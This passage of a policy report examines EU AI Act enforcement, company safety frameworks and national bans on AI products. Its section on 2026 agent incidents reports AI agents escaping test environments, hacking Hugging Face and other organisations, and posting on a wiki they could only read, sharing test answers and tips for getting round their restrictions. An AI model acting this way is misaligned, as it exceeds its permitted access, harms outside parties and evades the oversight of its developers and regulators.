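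- **Article 101, fines.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm. The €15m figure sets the limit only for companies with turnover below €500m.

Article 93 lets the Commission issue an exclusion order, which was worth far more than a fine in the earlier calculation. The order works best against a model that the developer runs on its own servers. If anyone can download the model, an order can stop the provider from distributing it but won't delete the copies people already have.

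The AI Office started with the mildest of these powers. On 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, it sent its first formal requests for information, each titled "Simple request for information". It had evidently prepared them in advance. Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in the EU, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Since sending the requests, the Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents involving their agents.

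### What developers had already been doing

Several developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By March 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a Californian organisation that evaluates frontier models. The EU therefore can't take credit for the existence of frameworks, though it might for filling gaps in them.

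Papadatos described those gaps in July 2025, just as the Code came out. No company's framework fully covered all four of the Code's risks. Anthropic's did not cover manipulation and had little on cyberattacks, while Meta's left out loss of control. Companies generally tested whether a model had a dangerous ability but did not estimate how likely or how severe the resulting harm would be. Some published reports on new models irregularly, and many reports left out safety tests.

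Little had visibly changed by that November. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared the frameworks then in use with the Code. OpenAI's framework dated from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, before the Code was final. xAI had issued a new version in August and Google DeepMind in September, but the timing is weak evidence of EU influence, because Meta had also updated its framework on 14 July, four days after the Code appeared, and then refused to sign.

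The frameworks were also poor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a December study with authors from the research organisation SaferAI, gave Anthropic the top score, 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Many commitments were so vague that a reader couldn't predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that copied the best existing practice from each of its competitors would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a lot without developing new practices.

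### What they changed afterwards

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since published separate documents for regulators. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, days before California's SB 53 took effect, and said the law required it. The timing and the stated reason suggest that the Californian law prompted the document. In its account of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says the framework also serves "other regulatory requirements", while its older scaling policy remains its statement of what good practice should be. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the EU's Code, it said the Code advanced values it had long championed, which doesn't suggest that it expected to change much.

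OpenAI's case is more informative. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, five months after California's SB 53 took effect and about two months before the EU could enforce its rules. The document serves as both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the Code. OpenAI says the document is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". Its announcement (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy since 2023, "the foundation" of its approach to serious risks.

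Comparing the new document with earlier practice and with California's law helps to isolate the EU's contribution:

| Practice | Before the Code | Does SB 53 require it? | OpenAI's 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Common | Yes | New document based on an older policy |
| Manipulation as a risk | Missing from some frameworks | No | Included, without risk tiers |
| Estimates of likelihood and severity | Rare | Not specifically | Says OpenAI makes them for three risks; gives no figures |
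| Report on each model | Common but uneven | Yes | Adds a check every six months on whether to update it |
| Outside evaluation | Voluntary | Only disclosure | Says OpenAI "may" seek it |
| Incident reports to a government | Mostly voluntary | Yes | General procedure for all legal deadlines |
| Risk oversight by a European board | None known | No | Directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary |

The best evidence for an EU effect is OpenAI's decision to cover manipulation again. OpenAI dropped this risk from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, according to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. The risk returned in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote partly to meet EU rules. The Code lists manipulation among its four risks, while California's SB 53 does not, and there is no other obvious reason for its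 return.

The change is small, however. OpenAI defines three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control. It defines none for manipulation, which gets only a heading and a paragraph calling the company's approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring how people use a model after release works better than testing the model beforehand. That may be true of influence campaigns, which depend heavily on what the people running them do. But the Code calls for measurable limits for each risk, and OpenAI's public document has none for manipulation.

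The estimates of likelihood and severity could be a more important change, since the Code calls for them and companies rarely made them before. OpenAI says it now makes such estimates for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But its published tiers still describe only what a model can do, so outsiders can't check how it estimates harm or whether the estimates affect its decisions. The AI Office could request the estimates under Article 91, and doing so would be worthwhile.

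OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The subsidiary almost certainly has this role because of EU law. The arrangement gives the Commission a legal entity and named directors inside the EU to deal with, but it doesn't show that the directors in Dublin could stop a release planned in San Francisco.

OpenAI will also consider every six months whether the Model Reports for its most capable models need updating. It won't update one if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. At the rate OpenAI releases models, those exceptions could cover a large share of cases.

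OpenAI's framework is weakest on outside testing, where the Code would have changed its practices most. The Code says that signatories "will ensure" independent evaluation, except for similarly safe models. The framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, possibly including evaluators. It is also vague on security, describing encryption, access controls and staff screening without saying which outside attackers these are meant to stop. The public document is only a summary, so the version that the AI Office receives may be more specific. But the public evidence doesn't show that the Code made OpenAI test its models more thoroughly or guard them better.

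OpenAI gave its own account two months later, in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July. The company says it has strengthened its approach "in line with the EU framework". Most of its examples are practices it says it has followed "for years", such as testing models before release, recruiting outside experts to attack them and publishing system cards (its reports on new models). The newer items are the Frontier Governance Framework and a programme that gives European cyber agencies and companies its most advanced models for defence. OpenAI links the programme to a separate Commission plan on cybersecurity. OpenAI had every reason to credit the EU's rules, because the regulator would be able to fine it two days later. Its list still contains very little that the Code could have caused, which suggests that the Code has changed little at the company.

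### Can the AI Office check what companies tell it?

The Code relies heavily on companies' own statements. A developer writes its framework, chooses its limits, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are acceptable. OpenAI says its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment" of the evidence, which leaves it considerable discretion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outsiders had done little to assess whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because they have little public information and no standard auditing method.

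Articles 91 and 92 let the AI Office seek information beyond the public summaries. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for companies that build on a model, and for whistleblowers. Since August 2026, employees with contracts under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation. This will help only some of the people who know most, because many of the developers' researchers work in California or London. The Office also needs enough staff to use its formal powers.

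The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, a European think tank, has called the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

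A rough calculation suggests that half of the 36 people could test the main releases of the leading developers. If a thorough evaluation takes six people twenty working days, the minimum access time that the Code recommends, 18 people could run three evaluations at once, or about 33 in a working year of 220 days. The other 18 would have to read every Model Report, follow up every incident and support every legal case, while the companies can assign hundreds of people to each.

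The Office can reduce its workload by appointing outside experts and by making developers pay for independent evaluation, as the Code already requires. It has also hired a lead scientific adviser. *AI giants get compliance warning* (Borak, 2026) reported an expectation that the Office would begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security, so it should not need to write separate questions for each company. But outside evaluators are also scarce, and many depend on the developers for access or work. A small unit can probably investigate only one or two companies well at a time. If every developer knows this, each can hope that the Office will investigate a different company.

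### Vague thresholds

The Code requires developers to keep risks at an acceptable level but lets them define that level. Papadatos contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for the risk that an AI model helps someone make a virus, and he accepts that regulators would struggle to set limits for every risk. He defends the Code because it at least makes companies choose their limits in advance, when they are under less pressure to release a finished model.

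That defence works only if the limits are precise enough to bind. OpenAI's highest tier for cyberattacks covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The framework doesn't define "many", so a company could in good faith interpret the limit differently once it has a finished model waiting for release.

The European Commission has begun to clarify some of the Code's wording. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets the commitment on who in a company is responsible for managing risk. It divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and provides a detailed checklist that officials can use to see whether a company has left a responsibility unassigned. The checklist doesn't help them decide how much risk is too much,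 which is the harder part of the Code to enforce.

Because the rules are vague about how much risk is acceptable, the Commission will probably focus on enforcing procedural requirements. To fine a company for accepting too much risk, it would have to defend its own view of "acceptable" in court. It can far more easily prove that a Model Report was late, an incident went unreported or a company ignored a request. Those cases would mostly change documents and incident reports, the two shallowest of the six levels.

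The Commission has also been patient about deeper changes. In its *General FAQ* on the Code, it accepted that signatories might need time to put all the measures in place, such as those on cybersecurity. That was reasonable in August 2025, three weeks after the Code appeared, but by December 2026 an official could fairly ask each company which measures it still hadn't finished.

### Making the paperwork usable elsewhere

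If the EU mainly gets documents, it could get ones that other governments can also use. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Harvard fellow Joel Christoph (2026) argues that most of the EU's influence lies here. He imagines a compliance team preparing its company's first Model Report, which it can write for Europe alone or in a form that regulators in other countries can also read and accept. He says the EU should aim to make the second option cheaper.

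He treats evaluation, documentation and incident reporting as a single process. Evaluations produce claims about what a model can do, and other regulators learn of those claims through the documentation. Incident reports then show where the claims were wrong, so that testers can improve their methods. The process fails if each company reports in its own format, because a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra can't tell whether a test was good enough and has to repeat it.

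Christoph therefore wanted the AI Office to publish a standard template for test summaries before enforcement began in August 2026. Each summary would identify the version of the model tested, who tested it, what access they had and how they tried to bring out the model's abilities. It would also state the statistics they used, the dangers they covered and the known limits of the test. Companies could still use different methods. He also asked for minimum conditions for outside evaluators and a public classification of incidents that matches the OECD's. Safety institutes in different countries would agree on what an evaluation report must contain, without having to agree on how safe a model should be.

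This would lower the cost of complying outside the EU, which is one of the factors in whether a company applies European rules worldwide. OpenAI's framework gives the argument some support, since the company chose to write one document for both California and the EU. But it also shows the risk that a company writing for several regulators at once may choose wording loose enough to satisfy all of them, as OpenAI did with outside evaluation. Christoph's template would make that harder, because a company that had used no outside testers would have to leave the box empty.

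Christoph accepts that countries hoping to build their own AI industries may prefer their own tests, even if those cost more. For a country that mostly imports AI, the least burdensome demand may be a copy of the full Model Report that a developer has already written for the EU, delivered on the same day the EU receives it. The developer would have to agree to share confidential material with a second government, but it wouldn't have to run any new tests.

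## Enforcing market conditions: the EU and the agent incidents of 2026

The AI Office had to apply its new powers to real incidents almost at once. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, and two more OpenAI incidents became public in September. Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission has questioned both companies and publicly mentioned a recall, but it hasn't opened a formal case.

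### Four incidents

The most serious incident was probably the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped its test environment and hacked the platform. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations.

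The other two incidents date from May but became public later. In one, thousands of OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers. They had permission to read the site but not to post on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). They still left about 18,000 messages, sharing test answers and tips for getting around their restrictions, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). Researchers published an account on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026).

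The last incident is disputed. On 11 September independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used the registry, but said they had done so only for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* gives both accounts.

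### What the Commission did

On 31 July, two days before the new powers began, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) presents the statement as a response to the Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins.

The first formal requests for information followed on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described them two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions covered three things:

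- how a company stops people, or the AI itself, from stealing a model
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators, and what it does with their advice
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules.

Virkkunen would not say who had received the safety questions, but she said some providers had received none because the Commission was already in close contact with them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal talks with the Office. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been sent questions in the first round because they were cooperating, even though their agents had just broken into other organisations.

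The Commission became blunter in September. On 7 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it had received an incident report and was looking into the wiki takeover. On 11 September, the day of the RubyGems report, he said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

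On 9 October Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese firms had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Five days later Euronews reported that the requests to the two American companies concerned the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

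It is unclear when the two companies received these requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, says October. But in speeches that month, Virkkunen listed the same three topics as in August (security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that she told the Commission's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Office may have sent a second batch in October, or Virkkunen may have been describing the first, in which case the companies could have had about six weeks longer to answer than the October headlines suggest.

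In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions. They were better than the August ones because an answer would show whether the companies' practices had changed.

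On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. According to Stanciuc's account of the report, the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies received". As of 6 December the Commission had announced no proceedings.

### What OpenAI reported to Brussels

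According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the AI Office under the AI Act of the Hugging Face attack but filed no formal report on RubyGems. Sources disagree about the wiki.

The Brussels Times, Deccan Chronicle and Cornelißen understood Regnier to mean that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not. In the AFP story, Regnier said "We have indeed received an incident report" in answer to questions about the wiki, so the majority reading is more natural, though he could conceivably have meant the Hugging Face report. The Commission has not published the report or said when it arrived, so it is impossible to tell which incident it covers or whether OpenAI met its deadline.

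The EU's influence should be judged by when OpenAI reported the wiki. If it did so in August, the AI Act had given the EU information that the public didn't have. If it did so on 5 or 6 September, the researchers who exposed the incident deserve most of the credit.

OpenAI may not have had to report the wiki. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't obviously fit any of these. Constantin found that the wiki did not fit neatly into the Code's categories either. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face attack much better than it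 fits the wiki.

A company in doubt about whether to report an incident has a commercial reason to stay silent, since reporting can look like admitting a breach. The Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which is meant to remove that reason. Hennis thinks this made it easier for OpenAI to file above the legal threshold. But OpenAI filed nothing about the RubyGems incident, although the same clause was available. Euractiv infers from these choices that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty to report fairly narrowly.

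### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission also has to show that the Act applies to these incidents at all. Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The lawyers who doubt it have a simple argument:

1. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market.
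2. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents were taking part in tests when they attacked outside organisations.
3. Therefore the duties to assess risks and report incidents did not apply to those attacks.

The first premise is close to the wording of Article 2, and there are good policy reasons for it. Developers need to be able to test what a model does when nobody is restraining it, and a law that punished every alarming result would encourage them to run fewer tests or write less down. A company might also fairly argue that Parliament and the member states chose to exempt research, and that the Commission can't remove the exemption just because a test made the news.

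But the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market, so it doesn't apply to tests of a model already on sale. It also excludes "testing in real world conditions". That exclusion won't help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as something a developer sets up deliberately, and OpenAI didn't plan to test its agent on Hugging Face's servers.

The second premise therefore depends on which models were involved and whether they were on sale at the time:

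| Model under test | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Already on sale in the EU | The exemption doesn't fit, and the Commission has a strong case |
| Not yet on sale, but released later | Contested |
| Never released | The companies have a strong case |

The middle row is the difficult one. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Including development would make little sense if events during development never counted. The people who spoke to Bloomberg similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies can reply that Article 55 applies to a provider only once it puts a model on the market, and that a duty to consider development risks is not a duty to report everything that goes wrong in a laboratory.

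The Commission could also act without settling whether the test itself was exempt. Under the Code, which both companies signed, a company must reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. The same kinds of event are grounds for updating a Model Report. Hennis points out that near misses appear three times in the Code and never in the Act. Suppose an unreleased model breaks out of a test environment and the company has a similar model on sale. The break-out is evidence about the model on sale, so the company has to take it into account even if the test was exempt. The Commission could then investigate whether the company revised its risk assessment for the model on sale, which the Act plainly covers.

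All four incidents also happened before the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August, and the companies will probably argue that it can't fine them for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued after that date, such as leaving a weak safeguard in place or never filing a required report.

No single incident gives the Commission an ideal case. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, which did the clearest harm, but not the RubyGems incident, where the harm is disputed and may fall below the threshold. The Commission would probably do better to use several incidents as evidence of how the companies assessed and contained a known risk than to try to prove that failing to report one incident broke the law. For such a case, it would need to know how many incidents there were and what changes have been made since, and it asked about both in November.

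Other governments can avoid much of this argument by writing laws that require developers to report whenever one of their models enters or alters a computer system without the system owner's permission, whether the model is on sale, in testing or in use by staff. The research exemption could still cover everything that stays inside the company.

### What changed at the companies

The four checks used earlier (timing, stated reasons, regional differences and other possible causes) give mixed results for Brussels.

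| Change | Date | Level of practice | Did the EU cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notifies the AI Office about Hugging Face | By late August | Incident reports | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI reports the wiki (disputed) | By 7 September | Incident reports | Probably, with help from publicity |
| OpenAI publishes a framework for reporting misbehaviour | 16 September | Published documents | At most in part |
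| OpenAI and Anthropic answer formal questions | By early December | Incident reports | Yes |
| Either company contains its agents better | Unknown | Training or internal use | No public evidence |

The Hugging Face notification is the clearest success. Euractiv describes OpenAI as having notified the Office under the Act, and no law outside Europe would make a Californian company report to an office in Brussels. Australia learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal in June, according to "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026). The incidents were different, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself, but it is what one would expect if a reporting duty worked.

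The new reporting framework is the change a regulator would most like to claim credit for. OpenAI promised it on 5 September, one day after researchers exposed the wiki incident, two days before the Commission first commented on the wiki and six days before it mentioned a recall. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for such disclosures and that it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world. This explanation is mildly embarrassing and doesn't single out the EU. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, found that the incident had renewed questions about the company's transparency, which would have been reason enough to act.

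The EU may still have influenced the framework informally. The AI Office had been in close contact with OpenAI for months, and a company that expects formal questions has a reason to improve its procedures before they arrive. A draft of the framework from before 4 September would help settle this, if the Office could obtain one. Without such evidence, the EU can claim only that it was one of several sources of pressure.

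The framework has at least produced disclosures. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (Fortune, October 2026). Most had therefore gone unpublished for months.

The effect on safeguards is harder to assess. On the weekend after the recall warning, the heads of leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to strengthen their safety work, but the warning may not have caused the agreement. Euractiv attributes it to a call for coordination by Anthropic's chief executive. The RubyGems revelations had also come out on the same day as the warning, and current and former employees were speaking publicly about the risks. Two weeks later the companies signed an accord at the White House, so their home government was pressing them at the same time.

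In September the Commission said it was talking with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to their alignment and control techniques. In November it was still asking the companies what they had changed. Their answers aren't public, so outsiders can't yet attribute any deeper testing or tighter control of agents to the Commission.

### Where the process went wrong

The AI Office learned of the incidents from others. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July incidents themselves, and outside researchers exposed the two May incidents about four months after they happened. The Code already lists watching public forums and software repositories for signs of how models are being used, a monitoring method that might have caught the wiki takeover much sooner. Hennis points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it was doing this. The Office could do some of this monitoring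 too, although it has few staff. In June, about 40 of its 140 people worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The vague threshold made matters worse. Regnier warned in September that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take. That is fair, but the Commission had not been precise about which incidents it wanted reported. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) uses the wiki to show why companies need to record events that fall short of the legal definition. A regulator that sees only serious incidents will miss the pattern of smaller ones that came before.

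Enforcement is also slow. About four and a half months passed between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack and Bloomberg's report that proceedings were on the way. Models improve a good deal in that time, and the product the Commission eventually investigates may no longer be on sale. Civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to use all of the EU's powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about themselves.

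The Commission has reasons to be cautious, but they don't explain why it might have left the two companies out of its first round of formal questions. This is the first case under untested powers, against companies that can afford excellent lawyers, and a court defeat on the research exemption would weaken every later case. The detailed procedures, which only entered into force on 10 August, give a company the right to see the file and reply in writing to preliminary findings before any fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A formal question doesn't commit the Commission to a penalty, and it makes the answer more reliable because the Act allows fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading replies.

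### A procedure for the next incident

An official elsewhere could copy the EU's sequence and fix its weak points. The steps would be:

1. **Define the trigger in advance.** Require a report within 72 hours of the developer learning that a model has entered or altered an outside system without permission. Ask for a regular log of near misses as well.
2. **Give victims and researchers a way to report directly.** The owner of a small website may notice a swarm of agents before the developer does, and has less reason to keep quiet.
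3. **Send a formal request within days.** Send it even to a company that is already cooperating, and publish the date and the recipient. The questions can stay confidential.
4. **Ask for facts that decide the case.** Which model was it, and was it on sale? When did staff first know? Whom did it affect, and in which countries? Which safeguard failed, and what has the company changed since?
5. **Set the escalation dates at the start.** In the EU, an unanswered request can lead to a second one and then to a fine. A regulator can announce when it will move from questions to testing the model, and from testing to a formal case.
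6. **Negotiate a binding change before imposing a penalty.** An EU order to change or withdraw a model normally follows a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments. Cornelißen notes that the Commission can then make those commitments binding.

The last step is the EU's best chance to change developers' deeper safety practices. A binding commitment could require an outside evaluator to test the environments in which a company runs its agents, whereas a fine only punishes the company for what its agents did in the summer. The commitment would have to be as specific as any other demand, or the company would just add another paragraph to its safety framework.

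Formal proceedings would strengthen the Commission's position in that negotiation. A decision would almost certainly come in 2027 or later, when Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $1.5bn. If opening a case raised the chance of that fine from 10% to 30%, Anthropic's expected cost of defiance would, on the earlier assumptions, rise from about $200m to about $500m a year. The company could rationally accept a good deal of outside testing to avoid that, provided it believed the Commission would pursue the case to a decision.

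## Suspending or blocking a single product

Regulators can act much faster by applying an older law to a single product than by using the AI Act, under which a decision against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably take until 2027. In 2023 Italy's privacy authority forced ChatGPT off the Italian market within two days, and within a month OpenAI had made a series of changes to restore it. Governments have since used privacy, communications and online safety law against the Chinese developer DeepSeek and xAI's chatbot Grok.

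### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order under Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets a regulator temporarily limit how a company uses personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no adequate legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models.

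The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It applied to Italians' personal data, not to ChatGPT itself, but OpenAI could hardly run the service without that data, so it blocked Italian users. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is available again in Italy* (2023) reports that by 1 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government.

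The negotiation was short. OpenAI wrote on 3 April, its leaders met the regulator by video on 5 April, and two letters followed. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them before the Garante would suspend the ban, with a deadline of 30 April. They included:

- a public notice explaining how OpenAI trains its models on people's data
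- tools for objecting to that use, and for correcting or deleting false personal information
- a page asking Italian users their age
- a new legal basis for training on users' data, which OpenAI could no longer justify by its contract with them

The other two conditions, a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media, fell due in May.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the first order. Several conditions covered only people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI applied its changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Some of the new information also went to users outside Europe, according to a Garante statement quoted in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had good reason to go beyond Italy because it had no recognised European establishment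 at the time, so any other national authority under the GDPR could have issued its own order.

The Garante fared much worse in court. In late 2024 it fined OpenAI €15m, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes as the first GDPR fine on generative AI. A Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to PPC Land (2026), the court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland's regulator, as other European authorities had done. When a company has a main establishment in Europe, that country's regulator leads cross-border cases, and Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in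 Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only final GDPR decision of its kind, so the annulment left Europe with none.

Even after the ruling, a national authority could repeat the 2023 order, because Article 66 of the GDPR still allows it to take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. But a final decision about OpenAI would now have to come from Ireland's data protection authority.

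The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to run the information campaign, though the court never tested this finding. If it is right, OpenAI met the conditions for restoring its product but neglected one that was due afterwards. A regulator should therefore require the conditions it cares about most to be met before it lifts the block.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. Italy opened an investigation and blocked the company from processing Italian users' data, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2025).

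South Korea took a softer approach. DeepSeek admitted that it had overlooked some of the country's privacy rules, and on 15 February its app was removed from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's app stores. PBS News reported that the company had agreed to work with the Personal Information Protection Commission before relaunching, so this was closer to a negotiated pause than a ban. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use DeepSeek on a computer.

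In April, the commission reported that DeepSeek had transferred personal information to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. It had also sent the text of users' prompts to a Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. According to a report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre site, DeepSeek told the commission that it had stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April, 54 days after the pause began.

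Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days. DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean, and users could now refuse to have their information sent abroad. But Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the company only "partially accepted" the government's recommendations.

A privacy regulator can therefore get changes from a Chinese developer as well as an American one. It helped that Apple and Google, which control the app stores most phone users rely on, have large businesses in South Korea and had little reason to defend DeepSeek.

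### Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could post someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it. They made at least 23,000 sexual images of children this way, according to a figure cited by Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. X and xAI are both Elon Musk's companies, and they faced several governments at once:

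- **5 January 2026.** Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X replied on time.
- **8 January.** xAI restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers.
- **10 and 11 January.** Indonesia blocked Grok, and Malaysia followed a day later.
- **12 January.** Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X.
- **15 January.** Ofcom noted that X had announced measures to stop the Grok account making intimate images of people.
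- **About 23 January.** Malaysia lifted its block.
- **26 January.** The European Commission opened an investigation of its own.
- **1 February.** Indonesia let Grok return.

Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026) dates the restriction to subscribers two days before any country blocked Grok and more than two weeks before the EU opened its investigation. AFP's account in The News International nevertheless presents the restriction as a response to that investigation. Ofcom's letter and the public outrage may have contributed to the restriction. The stronger measures in the middle of the month followed both blocks and Ofcom's formal investigation, so they can't be credited to any single government.

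The blocks ended with promises. Indonesia restored access after X gave written guarantees that it would obey national law and improve its safeguards (Carmona, 2026, *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment*). The ministry kept the right to suspend Grok again. Malaysia's regulator cited "additional preventive and security measures" but did not name any (The Jakarta Post, 2026). It had also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, but gave no details about those either.

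Reuters found that, despite the promises, Grok was still producing sexualised images of people, even when the user had said that the person hadn't consented. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, October 2026) reports this finding and the progress of Ofcom's case. By then, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had started deciding whether X had broken the law. X had meanwhile fixed a fault that let users see pornography without proving their age.

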